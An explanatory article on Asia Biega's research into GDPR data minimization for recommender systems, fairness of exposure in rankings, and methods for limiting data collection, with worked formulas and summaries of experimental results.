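# Asia J. Biega on data minimization, fair ranking and accountability in algorithmic systems

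## Who Asia Biega is and the terms her work uses

Asia J. Biega is a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy in Bochum, Germany. She studies what happens when search engines, recommender systems and similar online services have to follow legal and ethical principles. According to *Women in IT Security*, a profile published by CASA, the cybersecurity research cluster at Ruhr University Bochum, she is a tenure-track faculty member who leads the institute's Responsible Computing group, and a principal investigator at CASA. She took her doctorate at the Max Planck Institutes for Informatics and for Software Systems, with a thesis called "Enhancing Privacy and Fairness in Search Systems". Her homepage also lists work on privacy infrastructure at Google and, before she moved to Bochum, a position in Microsoft Research Montréal's group on fairness, accountability,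 transparency and ethics in AI (FATE). Her speaker biography at CPDP, a conference on privacy and data protection, mentions service as an external expert for the European Commission and the Council of Europe's Rodotà Award.

Nearly all of her papers have co-authors, several of them lawyers or social scientists. In the keynote abstract *From regulations to implementations*, Biega states in her own name the problem these papers share, which is that the number of regulations keeps growing, yet information systems often fall short when they put the requirements into practice.

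### Turning a principle into a measure

Operationalizing a principle means turning it into a definition that someone can measure or compute. Data minimization is one principle that needs such a definition. Under this rule in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, personal data must be "limited to what is necessary" for the purpose at hand.

Suppose a programmer at a film recommendation service has 70 ratings from each user and is told to keep only the necessary ones. Each rating may help a little, and the law does not specify how much a rating must help to count as necessary. Before deleting any ratings, the programmer needs a measure of how well the service works and a limit on how far that measure may fall. The programmer also needs to know whether the limit applies to the average user or to each user. The rest is routine. The programmer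 hides ten ratings, runs the system again and compares the scores.

Official guidance had not made these choices. The examples from the British data protection regulator concerned debt collectors who record people's names and employers who record blood types, as Biega, Potash and colleagues (2020), in *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization*, noted. Names and blood types rarely change. A log of clicks and ratings grows with every visit, and its value depends on what else is in it. Biega and Finck (2021), in *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems*, trace the gap to the design of the law itself: legislators wrote the GDPR as a general and technology-neutral text, while an algorithm can only sort data into "keep" and "discard" if it has a precise mathematical definition. (Michèle Finck, a law professor at the University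 of Tübingen, is a co-author of both papers.)

A measurable definition relies on a number that only stands in for what people care about. A search company may want satisfied users, for example, but it counts clicks or how often people rephrase a query after a poor result. A change can look like an improvement by one of these metrics but not by the other. If the law allows a company to collect whatever data improve its metric, the choice of metric determines how much it may collect. Biega and Finck accept this difficulty and add that in many settings, measuring compliance may cost too much, and automating it might require changing the contextual way that law works.

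### What the GDPR requires

The GDPR covers personal data, which is any information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. Film ratings very likely qualify, because earlier research showed that linking a private set of ratings to public data can identify the people who gave them. Most duties fall on the controller, the organization that decides why and how to process the data.

Purpose limitation comes first because every other test refers back to the controller's purpose. Article 5 of the GDPR allows collection of personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and forbids later use that is incompatible with them. Ireland's regulator, the Data Protection Commission, adds in *Principles of Data Protection* that the controller should determine the purposes at the time of collection. In an example from Biega and Finck, a shop that asks for an address to send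 a bill cannot use it to recommend products based on where the customer lives. The Article 29 Working Party, a body of European regulators that issued guidance before the GDPR applied, considered "improving user experience" too general a purpose. This is a problem for recommender systems, which use personal data for roughly that purpose, but Biega and Finck think "provide personalized video recommendations" would very likely be specific enough.

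Data minimization, in Article 5(1)(c), requires data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary. Both papers explain relevance with an online shop that asks for a customer's date of birth in order to recommend products. Unless the recommendations involve astrology, the date is irrelevant to the stated purpose and the shop may not ask for it.

Necessity requires the controller to find the smallest amount of personal data that serves the purpose. If less data would give similarly good results, the surplus is probably unlawful. This is somewhat stricter than the older European directive, which only ruled out "excessive" data. It also limits a shop that tries to get around the relevance test by declaring astrological recommendations to be its purpose. The date of birth would then be relevant, but a star sign depends only on the day and month, so the shop would still have to leave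 out the year.

Data minimization can require collecting more data, because it also requires that the data be adequate. A system with data on few people from a demographic group will often be inaccurate for that group, and the remedy may be to collect more data about its members. This is easy to miss when the discussion is only about quantities.

The word "necessary" is hard to apply to recommender systems. A service could recommend films from cinema ticket sales without knowing anything about its users, so in a strict sense it needs no personal data. The data only make the results better. The 2020 paper therefore interprets "necessary" as necessary for a given level of measured quality. This interpretation is a choice, and no court or regulator has to follow it.

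Article 5(2) adds accountability. The controller must comply with the principles and also "be able to demonstrate compliance with" them, in the wording reproduced by Advisera's *Article 5*. According to the legal commentary *Principles Relating to Processing (Article 5 GDPR)*, the accountability duty binds only the controller, while the other principles also bind a processor, a firm that handles data on the controller's behalf. Breaches can bring fines of up to €20 million or 4% of annual turnover.

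The controller also needs a legal basis under Article 6. One such basis is consent, which must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. A pre-ticked box does not count, and people may withdraw their consent at any time. Another is legitimate interest, which lets a controller process data without consent, provided that the person's interests do not outweigh the controller's. According to the commentary, the requirements for a legal basis and for data minimization are cumulative, so the controller must still minimize data when a user has supplied a legal basis by clicking "I agree".

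The rules on legitimate interest may soon change. In October 2026 the member states agreed on a negotiating position for amending the GDPR, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the text would expressly allow companies to develop and operate AI systems with personal data on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent. Many providers already rely on this basis, though lawyers dispute whether they may. The position is not law, and the European Parliament does not expect to settle its own until February 2027. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the member states would leave the GDPR's definition of personal data unchanged. If the checks remain cumulative, an easier legal basis would not by itself release AI developers from data minimization, and they would still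 need a way to tell how much data is necessary.

### How recommenders and search engines work

A recommender system predicts how a user would rate items they have not rated yet, then shows the items with the highest predicted ratings. The 2020 paper uses two standard methods.

The first, k-nearest neighbours, looks for people with similar taste. To predict what Ana would think of a film, the system finds the users most similar to her among those who have rated it (up to 30 in the paper) and takes a weighted average of their ratings, with more weight for closer matches. Similarity depends on the films that both people have rated. If Ben has always given the same ratings as Ana, his similarity to her is 1. If Carla's ratings always differ from Ana's by one star, hers is 0.5. Now Ben gives the new film 5 stars and Carla gives it 2. The prediction for Ana is

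$$\frac{1 \times 5 + 0.5 \times 2}{1 + 0.5} = 4.$$

If the system deletes most of Ana's ratings, it can compare her with other users on fewer films and may pick the wrong neighbours.

The other method is matrix factorization, which the paper calls SVD. It starts from the average of all ratings, corrects for how generous the user is and how well liked the film is, and adds a term for how well the film fits the user's taste. If the overall average is 3.5, Ana tends to rate 0.3 below average, the film tends to score 0.4 above it, and the taste term adds 0.5, the prediction is 3.5 − 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 4.1. The taste term comes from comparing two lists of 30 numbers, one for the user and one for the film. The system learns these numbers from past ratings, and they have no preset meaning. The method gives a sensible prediction even for a user with almost no history, because the overall average and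 the film's popularity come from other people's data.

A search engine gives each result a relevance score and sorts by it. The simplest kind matches the words of the query to the words on each page and gives more weight to distinctive words than to common ones. Some engines then use what they know about the user to reorder the top results. Job sites, ride-hailing apps and holiday rental platforms also produce rankings, but they rank people or people's livelihoods.

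When results are sorted, users give far more attention to the top positions than to the lower ones, often regardless of how good the results are. This is called position bias. If three drivers have relevance scores of 0.90, 0.89 and 0.88, and each position draws half as many views as the one above it, then out of 70 views the drivers get 40, 20 and 10. The first driver is about 2% more relevant than the third but gets four times the attention. In *Equity of Attention*, Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018) built a fairness measure on this mismatch between relevance and attention.

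### RMSE and NDCG

Root mean squared error (RMSE), one of two scores that recur in the experiments, is the typical size of the error in predicted ratings, so lower is better. If a user rated four films 4, 3, 5 and 2, and the system predicted 3.5, 3, 4 and 3, the errors are 0.5, 0, 1 and 1. Their squares add up to 2.25 and average 0.5625, and the square root of that average is 0.75. Squaring makes one large error count for more than several small ones with the same total.

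Small changes in RMSE are hard to interpret. MovieLens, the collection of film ratings that the 2020 study relied on most, uses a scale from 0.5 to 5 in half-star steps. In the part used as the system's own data, 61% of the ratings were 3, 3.5 or 4, so a system that always guessed near the middle would rarely be far off. For this reason, Biega and colleagues warn against reading too much into low error figures.

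NDCG, short for normalized discounted cumulative gain, looks at the order of the results and ignores the exact predictions. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Each result earns points for its relevance, and the formula divides those points by a number that grows as one moves down the list:

$$\text{DCG} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{2^{r(i)} - 1}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

$r(i)$ is the relevance of the result in position $i$, and $k$ is the number of results counted from the top. Dividing by the DCG of the best possible order gives NDCG. With three results of relevance 1, 0.5 and 0, the best order has a DCG of about 1.26. Swapping the top two lowers the DCG to 1.05 and the NDCG to 0.83, while swapping the bottom two lowers the NDCG only to 0.96. A mistake at the top lowers the score more, which is appropriate if people mostly look there.

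A system can do well on one score and badly on the other. If every prediction is one star too low, the RMSE is 1, but the order is still correct, so the NDCG is perfect. NDCG also depends on which order is used as the reference. The 2018 paper compares each reordered list with the system's original ranking, so an NDCG of 1 there means that reordering lost no ranking quality as measured by the system's own relevance scores, which may themselves be wrong.

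### The kinds of evidence

Biega and her co-authors use several kinds of evidence, which can support different claims. With synthetic data, the researchers invent the relevance scores, so they can see exactly how a method behaves under conditions they control, but not whether those conditions ever occur. With recorded data from real people, such as MovieLens, they can hide part of someone's history and measure how much worse the predictions get. They cannot see how that person would have reacted to the worse predictions, because the person never received them.

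Legal analysis can establish what a text requires and where regulators have left it open, but it cannot predict with certainty how a court will rule or show what companies actually do. Website audits provide some evidence of company practice because they record what a site shows its visitors or asks of them, but they cannot capture what happens on the company's servers. Biega and Finck point out that anyone can read a privacy policy, but checking whether a company follows it is harder. In 2021 they knew of no suitable method for testing from outside whether a system uses data to improve its service, as declared.

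Interviews reveal reasons and problems that researchers had not thought of. *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025), a study from Biega's group, draws on interviews with 20 people who work in visual art and design, writing or programming. A sample of that size can show what consent or compensation means to those workers and why, but not how common each view is. Surveys are better at showing how common a view is if the sample resembles the population, but they record what people say they would do, which may differ from what they do on a real website.

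## Fair exposure in rankings

Two almost equally good candidates cannot both be first in a ranking. Because of position bias, the one placed lower gets much less exposure, meaning the attention that comes from a person's or item's place in the list. Biega and colleagues concluded in 2018 that reordering a single list could not solve this problem, because any order still leaves one of the two below the other. If a site shows everyone the same list, the same people get less exposure every time.

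Their solution was amortized fairness, which means fairness over a series of rankings. Someone who gets less exposure than they deserve in one ranking can get more in a later one, so that their total exposure is fair.

### Exposure in proportion to relevance

The 2018 requirement is that each subject's accumulated exposure be proportional to their accumulated relevance. In each ranking, Biega and colleagues rescale the exposure values so that they add up to 1, and do the same with the relevance values. Proportional then means equal, and unfairness is the sum of the gaps:

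$$\text{unfairness} = \sum_i |A_i - R_i|$$

$A_i$ is the exposure that subject $i$ has accumulated so far and $R_i$ is the accumulated relevance.

Suppose two flats have relevance 0.51 and 0.49, and only the top place gets any attention. If the order is fixed, after 100 queries the flats have total exposure of 100 and 0 but total relevance of 51 and 49, so the gap is 49 + 49 = 98. If the site instead puts the first flat on top 51 times and the second 49 times, the gap is 0.

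The researchers acknowledge that proportionality is a moral choice. They took it from theories of equity in psychology and economics, which hold that rewards should match contributions. They also mention equal exposure as an alternative when a site's operators suspect that its scores are biased and cannot correct them, or when the site lists election candidates.

### Reordering with a floor on quality

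A site cannot plan 100 queries ahead, because it does not know what people will search for. The 2018 method therefore handles one query at a time. It looks at what each subject is owed so far and solves an integer linear program, a standard type of optimization problem in which some quantities must be whole numbers:

$$\text{minimize} \sum_i \sum_j \left|A_i + w_j - (R_i + r_i)\right| X_{ij}$$

Here $A_i$ and $R_i$ are the totals before the current query, $r_i$ is the subject's relevance to this query, and $w_j$ is the attention that place $j$ receives. $X_{ij}$ is 1 if subject $i$ goes in place $j$ and 0 otherwise. Each subject gets one place and each place gets one subject. The program can compute everything between the vertical bars in advance, so it only has to choose the values of $X_{ij}$.

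The remaining constraint protects the searcher by requiring the NDCG of the new list to be at least $\theta$. At $\theta = 1$ the program may swap only subjects with equal scores, and at $\theta = 0$ it may use any order.

With the two flats, putting the second one on top gives an NDCG of about 0.954. A floor of 0.95 allows this, so the program alternates between the flats, except around the fiftieth query, when the first flat gets two turns in a row. After 100 queries, the first flat has been on top 51 times and the second 49 times. A floor of 0.96 rules out the swap, and the gap grows by 0.98 with every query. A small change in the floor can therefore determine whether the second flat gets any exposure.

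The number of variables is the square of the number of subjects, so the 4,529 Airbnb listings in Hong Kong would require more than 20 million. Biega and colleagues therefore let the program reorder only 100 listings at a time. They chose the few most relevant listings, which guaranteed that some order would meet the quality floor, and filled the remaining places with the listings owed the most attention.

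### What the 2018 experiments found

The first experiments used 100 invented subjects. When all had the same relevance and only the top place got attention, a fixed order added 1.98 to the gap between attention and relevance with every ranking. Taking turns at the top brought the gap back to zero every 100 rankings without lowering quality. When relevance fell in a straight line from first to last, no subjects were tied, so every gain in fairness lowered quality somewhat. With quality floors below 0.8, the program still did better than the fixed order.

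The results for the third pattern, in which relevance fell exponentially, depended on the assumed attention weights, which is a weakness of the approach. When the researchers assumed that only the top place got attention, the program could not change the order at any floor of 0.5 or higher. They then assumed that attention halves with each place and stops after the fifth. Attention and relevance almost matched from the start, and the program only occasionally had to change the order. The subjects and their scores were the same in both cases, and neither assumption came from observing searchers. A site could estimate the weights from its own clicks, but the wrong weights would lead it to correct an unfairness that does not exist or miss one that does.

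For a more realistic test, Biega and colleagues used Airbnb listings from Boston (3,944), Geneva (1,728) and Hong Kong (4,529), with guests' review ratings as the measure of relevance. They repeated one ranking by overall rating 20,000 times. In a second test, they cycled 3,000 times through seven rankings by criteria such as cleanliness and location. The fixed order again became steadily more unfair. With no floor on quality and attention only for the top place, the gap returned almost to zero each time every listing had taken a turn at the top. Many listings had the same rating, and in the test with seven rankings even a floor of 1 worked very well. The loss of quality was often smaller than the floor allowed.

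The shortcut of 100 candidates made the gap grow linearly at one of the floors in Boston until about the 17,000th ranking, because none of the listings owed attention rated highly enough for the top place. A host in Geneva would get the top place once in 1,728 searches, and the measure does not account for whether the host can wait that long.

### Expected exposure

Adding up exposure over different queries creates another problem. A flat that is owed attention from people looking for a sea view might receive it from people who want to be near the station. *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* (Diaz, Mitra and colleagues, 2020), which Biega co-wrote, therefore measures exposure separately for each query. Its principle is that items of the same relevance grade should get the same exposure on average. A fixed list cannot achieve this, so the system draws a new order at random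 each time someone makes the query.

The target is the exposure each item would get if the system chose at random among all the ideal orders. The measure is the squared distance between this target $\epsilon^*$ and the system's actual average exposure $\epsilon$:

$$\|\epsilon - \epsilon^*\|^2 = \|\epsilon\|^2 - 2\,\epsilon^{\mathsf T}\epsilon^* + \|\epsilon^*\|^2$$

The first term is large when a few items get most of the exposure. The second rewards exposure for relevant items, and the third is constant for a given query. Suppose two items are equally relevant, and the top place has exposure 1 and the next has 0.5. The target for each item is the average, 0.75. A fixed order misses the target by 0.25 for each item, so the squared errors add up to 0.125. Choosing the order by coin toss before each search gives each item an average exposure of 0.75, so the error is 0.

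This solves the problem of mismatched queries, but the result now depends on where the boundaries between grades fall. If 0.51 and 0.49 fall in the same grade, the two flats should share the top place equally. If they fall in different grades, the ideal order always puts the first flat on top, the outcome the 2018 paper was meant to prevent.

In the experiments, drawing rankings with probabilities based on the relevance scores balanced relevance and equal exposure better than swapping items at random. Diaz and colleagues also trained a ranking model directly on their measure, using a public collection of 10,000 web search queries. The model scored 0.238 on a summary of that balance, where higher is better, against 0.229 for two conventional models, a statistically significant but small gain of 3.9%. A version that aimed for equal exposure between groups improved more, from 0.112 to 0.178,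 but its groups were bands of web pages with similar PageRank, a score based on links.

### The TREC track and the problem with relevance

TREC, an annual conference run by the US standards institute NIST, lets research teams test search systems on the same task. *Overview of the TREC 2019 Fair Ranking Track* (Biega, Diaz and colleagues, 2020) describes TREC's first competition on fairness. Teams received five sequences of 25,000 queries from the academic search engine Semantic Scholar and had to reorder the papers for each query. They did not know in advance which groups of authors the organizers would compare.

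The organizers compared each group's share of exposure with its share of relevance. If authors from developing economies had 20% of the relevance but 10% of the exposure, each of the two groups' shares would differ by 0.1, and the unfairness score would be the square root of 0.02, or about 0.14. A system that shuffled the papers at random did well on this score but had the worst ranking quality. The order of the systems also changed when the organizers grouped authors by citation record instead of by their country's economy, so a site could pass a fairness test with one set of groups and do badly with another.

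The organizers of the TREC Fair Ranking Track switched to expected exposure in 2020, according to *Overview of the TREC 2020 Fair Ranking Track* (2021). The survey *Fairness in Ranking* (2021) reports that the 2021 edition was about which Wikimedia articles editors should work on first.

The 2019 organizers pointed out a serious flaw in their data. They wanted to counteract the advantage of famous authors, but they counted a paper as relevant if someone had clicked on it, and people probably click more on papers by famous authors. This objection applies to every method that ties exposure to relevance. If guests' prejudice gives two equally good flats scores of 0.8 and 0.2, the 2018 program's target will be 80 and 20 turns at the top, and if it meets that target, the measured gap between exposure and relevance will be zero. Biega and colleagues assumed in 2018 that the scores were right.

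In *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking*, Balagopalan, Jacobs and Biega (2023) examined the assumption that relevance can stand for worth, which they suspected researchers had adopted mostly because it was convenient. They simulated clicks on three collections of 50,000 items, trained a ranking model on the clicks and compared its scores with the true labels. On average, better items got higher scores, and the scores stabilized during training and varied little between runs. But proportional exposure also requires the ratios between scores to be right. The scores failed this test for individual items, with correlations of 0.09, 0.23 and 0.27 against a threshold of 0.3, but passed it for group averages.

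The consequences were modest in these simulations. In one collection, the ratio of two groups' exposure per unit of relevance was 3.420 with the true labels and 3.407 with the model's scores. However, Balagopalan and colleagues took the true labels as a correct measure of worth, so their experiment can detect errors from clicks and training but not prejudice already in the labels.

### From exposure to drivers' earnings

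Exposure matters to people who work through a platform mainly because it brings income. In *Two-Sided Fairness for Repeated Matchings in Two-Sided Markets*, Sühr, Biega and colleagues (2019) applied the idea of taking turns directly to earnings. They had a month of records from a taxi platform in a large Asian city, covering 1,462 drivers and 231,268 jobs. The platform sent the nearest free taxi. The lower-earning half of the drivers received 28% of the income, and the top fifth received 40%.

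Sühr and colleagues proposed that drivers' income should, over time, be proportional to the hours they are available. They counted income as the distance of the paid trip minus the distance to the pick-up. They then replayed the month with different rules for assigning jobs and compared the results with those of the nearest-driver rule. Their inequality index is zero when everyone earns the same.

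| Rule | Total driver income | Inequality of total income | Inequality of income per active hour | Distance from driver to passenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest earner chooses first | −41.2% | −99.6% | −21.3% | +190.1% |
| Optimize for equal total income, drivers only | +0.3% | −13.1% | −6.6% | −1.3% |
| Optimize for equal hourly income, drivers only | −2.7% | +135.4% | +444.1% | +12.8% |
| Optimize for equal hourly income, drivers and passengers | +1.0% | −3.1% | −0.8% | −4.4% |

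Letting the lowest earner choose first made total incomes almost equal, but mostly by lowering them, because drivers spent so much time driving to distant passengers. The third rule backfired because the program compared everyone with the highest hourly income that any driver had reached. If that driver went offline, the target stayed out of reach. The program could then reduce the gap most easily by giving jobs to newcomers, because one job raises a newcomer's average more than a long-serving driver's.

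The last rule appears to benefit everyone, but it increases equality only slightly. The researchers also warned that the shorter distances to passengers were an artifact of where drivers happened to end up in their data. In the replay, drivers accepted every job the optimizer gave them, kept the same working hours and never left for a competitor. Real drivers might do otherwise, so the figures cannot show what they would have earned. The Airbnb experiments provide even less evidence about income because they included no bookings. *Fair ranking* (2022), a critical review by Patro and colleagues, makes the same complaint about the whole field, where methods often ignore delayed effects and how people on a platform respond.

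### The 2025 revision

*What's in a Query* (Balagopalan, Wang and colleagues, including Biega, 2025) revised the 2018 measure, partly because a sum over everyone can hide large individual gaps. A total gap of 100 could mean that 100 hosts are each off by 1, or that two hosts are each off by 50. The new measure, DistFaiR, uses the gap of whoever is furthest from their fair share.

Totals also don't show how exposure varies between queries. A doctor can get the same total from a little attention in every search or a lot in just one. DistFaiR can therefore compare the whole distribution of a person's exposure with the distribution of their relevance. The researchers tried three distances. One compares only the averages, and another also compares the spread. The third, the Wasserstein distance, sorts both sets of values, pairs them in order and averages the differences.

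The two flats show how much the choice of distance matters. With 51 and 49 turns at the top, their average exposure matches their average relevance exactly. But the first flat's exposure is always 1 or 0, while its relevance is always 0.51, so the Wasserstein distance is about 0.50. With a fixed order, the distance is 0.49 for both flats, so by this distance taking turns is slightly worse than never taking turns. The example is extreme because only one place gets any attention, but a site that picked this distance could have little reason to rotate its results.

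Balagopalan and colleagues also proved that, for a certain class of distances, the unfairness to any group is at most the unfairness to the worst-treated individual. The reason is easiest to see when the distance compares averages. A group's gap is the average of its members' gaps, and an average cannot exceed its largest member:

$$\left|\frac{1}{|g|}\sum_{i \in g}(A_i - R_i)\right| \le \max_i |A_i - R_i|$$

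In 2018 the researchers noted that perfect fairness to individuals implies fairness to groups. The new result also covers imperfect fairness, which is what occurs in practice. It only limits how unfairly a group can be treated, so a group's treatment can still get worse within that limit. On one of the synthetic datasets, the worst individual gap shrank by 62% while the worst group gap grew by 36%.

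The new method's clearest gain was on a dataset of 6,197 doctors and 60 queries. With the distance that compares averages, it reduced the worst individual gap by 69.8%, against 28.3% for the 2018 method, but NDCG fell to 0.85, compared with 0.89 for the 2018 method. On two synthetic datasets and a set of Wikipedia articles, the two methods were about equal. The 2018 method remained better on all four datasets at reducing the summed gap, which it was designed to do. A site's operators therefore have to choose whether to prioritize reducing the total gap or the worst individual one. The relevance scores for the doctors came from a language model that matched queries to patient reviews. It scored every doctor for "best dentist", including those who were not dentists, so the earlier doubts about relevance apply here too.

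The 2025 paper also questions whether exposure always benefits the person who gets it. For example, two dentists might be equally relevant to four searches, two for good dentists and two for rude ones. If one dentist tops both lists of good dentists and the other tops both lists of rude ones, each has exposure 2 and relevance 2, so the gap between exposure and relevance is zero. The researchers propose multiplying exposure and relevance by the query's polarity, which is +1 for a favourable query and −1 for an unfavourable one. The dentists' exposure is then +2 and −2, while each one's relevance adds up to 0, so the summed gap is 4.

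Every fairness measure the researchers tested changed when they included polarity. Rankings often turned out to be less fair than they had seemed, especially to groups, a false appearance of fairness that the researchers call "fairwashing". But measured unfairness sometimes fell instead. In one test, they counted only the four of 57 hiring queries that were about software jobs, as if a recruiter were looking for an engineer. Unfairness between men and women rose by 16% when they compared averages but fell by 90% when they used the Wasserstein distance.

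## Data minimization tested on recorded user ratings

Online services usually keep a complete history for each user, on the assumption that good recommendations depend on it. Biega, Saha Roy and Weikum (2017), in *Privacy through Solidarity*, tested what happens when the service never sees a complete history. They put a proxy between users and the service. The proxy sends each query or rating from one of many "mediator accounts", so every account contains data from several people.

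The results depend on how the proxy chooses the account. A random choice gives the most privacy, but a question about astronomy may end up among other people's questions about parenting, which are of no use to the search engine. The proxy can instead group each user's queries by topic and send each group to a random account. In a test with 975 users of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, this changed the order of about 9% of pairs of search results, compared with 13% when each query went to a random account.

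The evidence from recommendations was weaker. For 1,719 people who had rated music on Amazon, predicted ratings typically changed by about 0.7 stars on a five-star scale, even when the proxy kept genres together. People with varied interests did best, because their histories could be split into parts that still made sense separately. Someone with a single interest could hide it only by giving up personalized results.

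If a service can personalize results without exact profiles, it may also need less data. In 2020, Biega and colleagues set out to measure how much less data such a service would need.

### Two definitions of enough data

Suppose a service keeps only $k$ ratings from each user. Let $q_u(k)$ be the quality of user $u$'s recommendations with those ratings and $q_u(\text{all})$ the quality with all of them. Global data minimization means finding the smallest $k$ for which the average loss of quality over all users $U$ stays within a limit $\lambda$:

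$$\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u \in U}\big(q_u(\text{all}) - q_u(k)\big) \le \lambda$$

Per-user data minimization means finding the smallest $k$ for which no single user loses more than $\lambda$:

$$q_u(\text{all}) - q_u(k) \le \lambda \quad \text{for every } u \in U$$

Both formulas assume a score where higher is better. For RMSE, the typical error in predicted ratings, the subtraction runs the other way.

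If three users lose 0, 0.01 and 0.11, the average loss is 0.04, so with a limit of 0.05 the service satisfies the global definition but not the per-user one. Both definitions use the same $k$ for everyone, so under the per-user definition, one person whose taste is hard to predict can force the service to collect more data from all its users.

### What seven ratings can do

For the main experiment, the researchers took about 2,500 MovieLens users with at least 45 ratings each. They kept all the ratings from 70% of these users to represent data the service already had. For each of the remaining users, they set aside 30% of the ratings for testing and gave the algorithm only 1, 3, 7, 15 or at most 100 of the rest.

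They compared seven ways of choosing which ratings to keep: at random, the most recent, the user's favourites, the user's least favourites, the films with the most ratings, the films whose ratings varied most, and the films whose audience was most typical of the dataset. The table gives the RMSE for some of these choices.

| Algorithm and ratings kept | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
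| Matrix factorization, random | 0.876 | 0.861 | 0.843 | 0.828 | 0.818 |
| Matrix factorization, favourites | 0.886 | 0.913 | 0.974 | 0.999 | 0.818 |
| Nearest neighbours, random | 1.062 | 1.051 | 1.013 | 0.963 | 0.915 |
| Nearest neighbours, most-rated films | 1.064 | 1.007 | 0.966 | 0.935 | 0.915 |

When matrix factorization used seven random ratings per user, RMSE rose by only 0.025, although the algorithm went without about 86% of the average user's available ratings (about 90% counting the test ratings, which no version could use). The increase was about four times as large for nearest neighbours, because seven films leave little overlap with other users' ratings. Keeping the most-rated films instead of random ones helped by increasing that overlap.

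More data sometimes made predictions less accurate. When matrix factorization used only a user's favourite films, its error grew with each film added, up to 15. The researchers suspect that favourites give a skewed picture of someone's taste, and that adding more of them skews it further. A rule that only counts ratings would not account for this effect.

Matrix factorization did well partly because it starts from the overall average rating, adjusted for film and user. When the researchers removed that part of the formula, minimization caused larger errors. NDCG, which measures ranking quality, was 0.793 both with all of a user's ratings and with a single random one. But this score covered only the films set aside for testing, about 20 per user. The user had already chosen to watch all of them, and ranking them is easier than picking a good film out of thousands.

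The background data limit the result even more, because the recommendations depended heavily on other people's complete histories. With seven ratings from each minimized user, the service still held about 73% of all the ratings. Biega and colleagues assumed that a company could buy such data or collect them in countries without a minimization rule. They did not test what happens when every user supplies only seven ratings, as would happen at a new service that has to follow the rule from the start.

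### Losses that the average hides

The spread of errors across users looked almost the same before and after minimization, but individual users' errors changed considerably. Suppose Ana's error rises from 0.7 to 1.1 while Ben's falls from 1.1 to 0.7. The average and the spread do not change, but Ana's recommendations are much worse. A service could therefore pass the global test while failing the per-user test. Biega and colleagues did not choose a value for $\lambda$, so the experiment does not show how many ratings each definition would require.

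A service that wanted to collect more data only from people like Ana would struggle to identify them in advance. The researchers tried to predict each user's loss from six traits, including number of ratings, variety of genres and similarity to other users. With the nearest-neighbour algorithm and three ratings per user, these traits explained at most about 10% of the differences in loss between users. The loss probably depends a lot on which ratings are kept.

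User traits predicted losses better when the selection rule treated users differently. With matrix factorization and three favourites per user, the traits explained about 40% of the differences in loss. Harsh critics lost more under this rule because they may give even a favourite film three stars, which looks like indifference next to other people's ratings.

Users with the most accurate predictions on full data also tended to lose the most accuracy under minimization. Since a low RMSE means good predictions, this pattern suggests that minimization would hurt users the system serves well, although Biega and colleagues took it as a sign that minimization would hurt those already served badly. Some of the pattern may also be chance, because if a user's error was low partly by luck, almost any change to the predictions would tend to raise it.

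### Deciding when to stop collecting

The researchers could measure these losses because they already had all the ratings. A service that wants to avoid unnecessary collection does not, so it cannot check the value of data it has never seen. *Learning to Limit Data Collection via Scaling Laws* (Shanmugam, Shabanian and colleagues, 2022), which Biega co-wrote, proposed a way to estimate that value during collection. Its method, FIDO (Framework for Inhibiting Data Overcollection), predicts the performance curve, which relates the amount of data collected to the quality of the resulting model.

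FIDO repeats three steps:

1. The service collects a batch of ratings. In most of the experiments, a batch was 2% of the ratings available for collection.
2. It trains the recommender on larger and larger samples of the data collected so far, measures the error each time on ratings kept aside for this purpose, and fits a curve to the results.
3. It calculates the slope of the curve at the current amount of data, which estimates how much one more rating would reduce the error. If the slope is below a threshold, collection stops. Otherwise the service collects another batch.

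The curve has three parts because earlier research on machine learning had found three phases. With very little data a model performs poorly, then its error falls steadily, and finally more data hardly help. In each phase, FIDO describes the error after $n$ ratings with a power law that has its own $a$ and $b$:

$$f(n) = a\,n^{-b}$$

It places the boundaries between the phases where the values of $b$ differ most.

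A single power law shows why the slope is useful. If the error is $n^{-0.25}$, it is 0.1 at 10,000 ratings, and another 10,000 ratings reduce it by about 0.016. At 160,000 ratings the error is 0.05, and another 10,000 reduce it by less than 0.001. With a threshold of 0.0000002 per rating, one of those used in the experiments, the service would stop collecting at about 75,000 ratings because the error, though still falling, would be falling too slowly to justify more.

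Shanmugam and colleagues tested FIDO on recorded ratings of films and of places on Google, which the program revealed batch by batch. They compared its stopping points with those of an "oracle" that could use measurements from the whole dataset. The table shows the share of available ratings that each method collected before it stopped.

| Dataset | Threshold per rating | Oracle | FIDO | Single power law | Power law with exponential term |
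|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google places, 1,500 users | 0.0000002 | 41% | 42% | 61% | 25% |
| Google places, 1,500 users | 0.00000005 | 68% | 68% | 100% | 40% |
| MovieLens, 5,000 users | 0.0000002 | 23% | 25% | 27% | 13% |
| MovieLens, 5,000 users | 0.00000005 | 53% | 53% | 76% | 24% |
| MovieLens, 1,000 users | 0.0000002 | 79% | 68% | 100% | 36% |

The single power law collected too much data because it extrapolated the steep middle phase and missed the point where the curve flattens. The version with an exponential term flattened too early, so it stopped collecting too soon. FIDO was usually close to the oracle, though less so with 1,000 users, where the measurements were noisier. In a supplementary test, Shanmugam and colleagues found that FIDO did about as well with two power laws as with three, so modeling the first phase separately added little.

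FIDO finds the stopping point for a given threshold, but someone has to choose the threshold. For the larger MovieLens dataset, the two thresholds in the table lead to collecting either a quarter or half of the data. The same threshold can also have very different effects on services of different sizes. The error is an average over all users, so one more rating changes it less when there are more users. This probably helps explain why the oracle collected 79% of the ratings from 1,000 MovieLens users but only 23% from 5,000.

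A service could try to save data by asking only for the most informative ratings. Shanmugam and colleagues tested two methods that request the ratings they are least able to predict. For the same threshold, these methods often needed less data in total than random collection, but they took most of it from a small group of users. Those users tended to get better recommendations in return, and some might accept the exchange if asked. The researchers recommend random collection, partly because of this uneven collection and partly because the selective methods did worse when the initial data left out some users or items.

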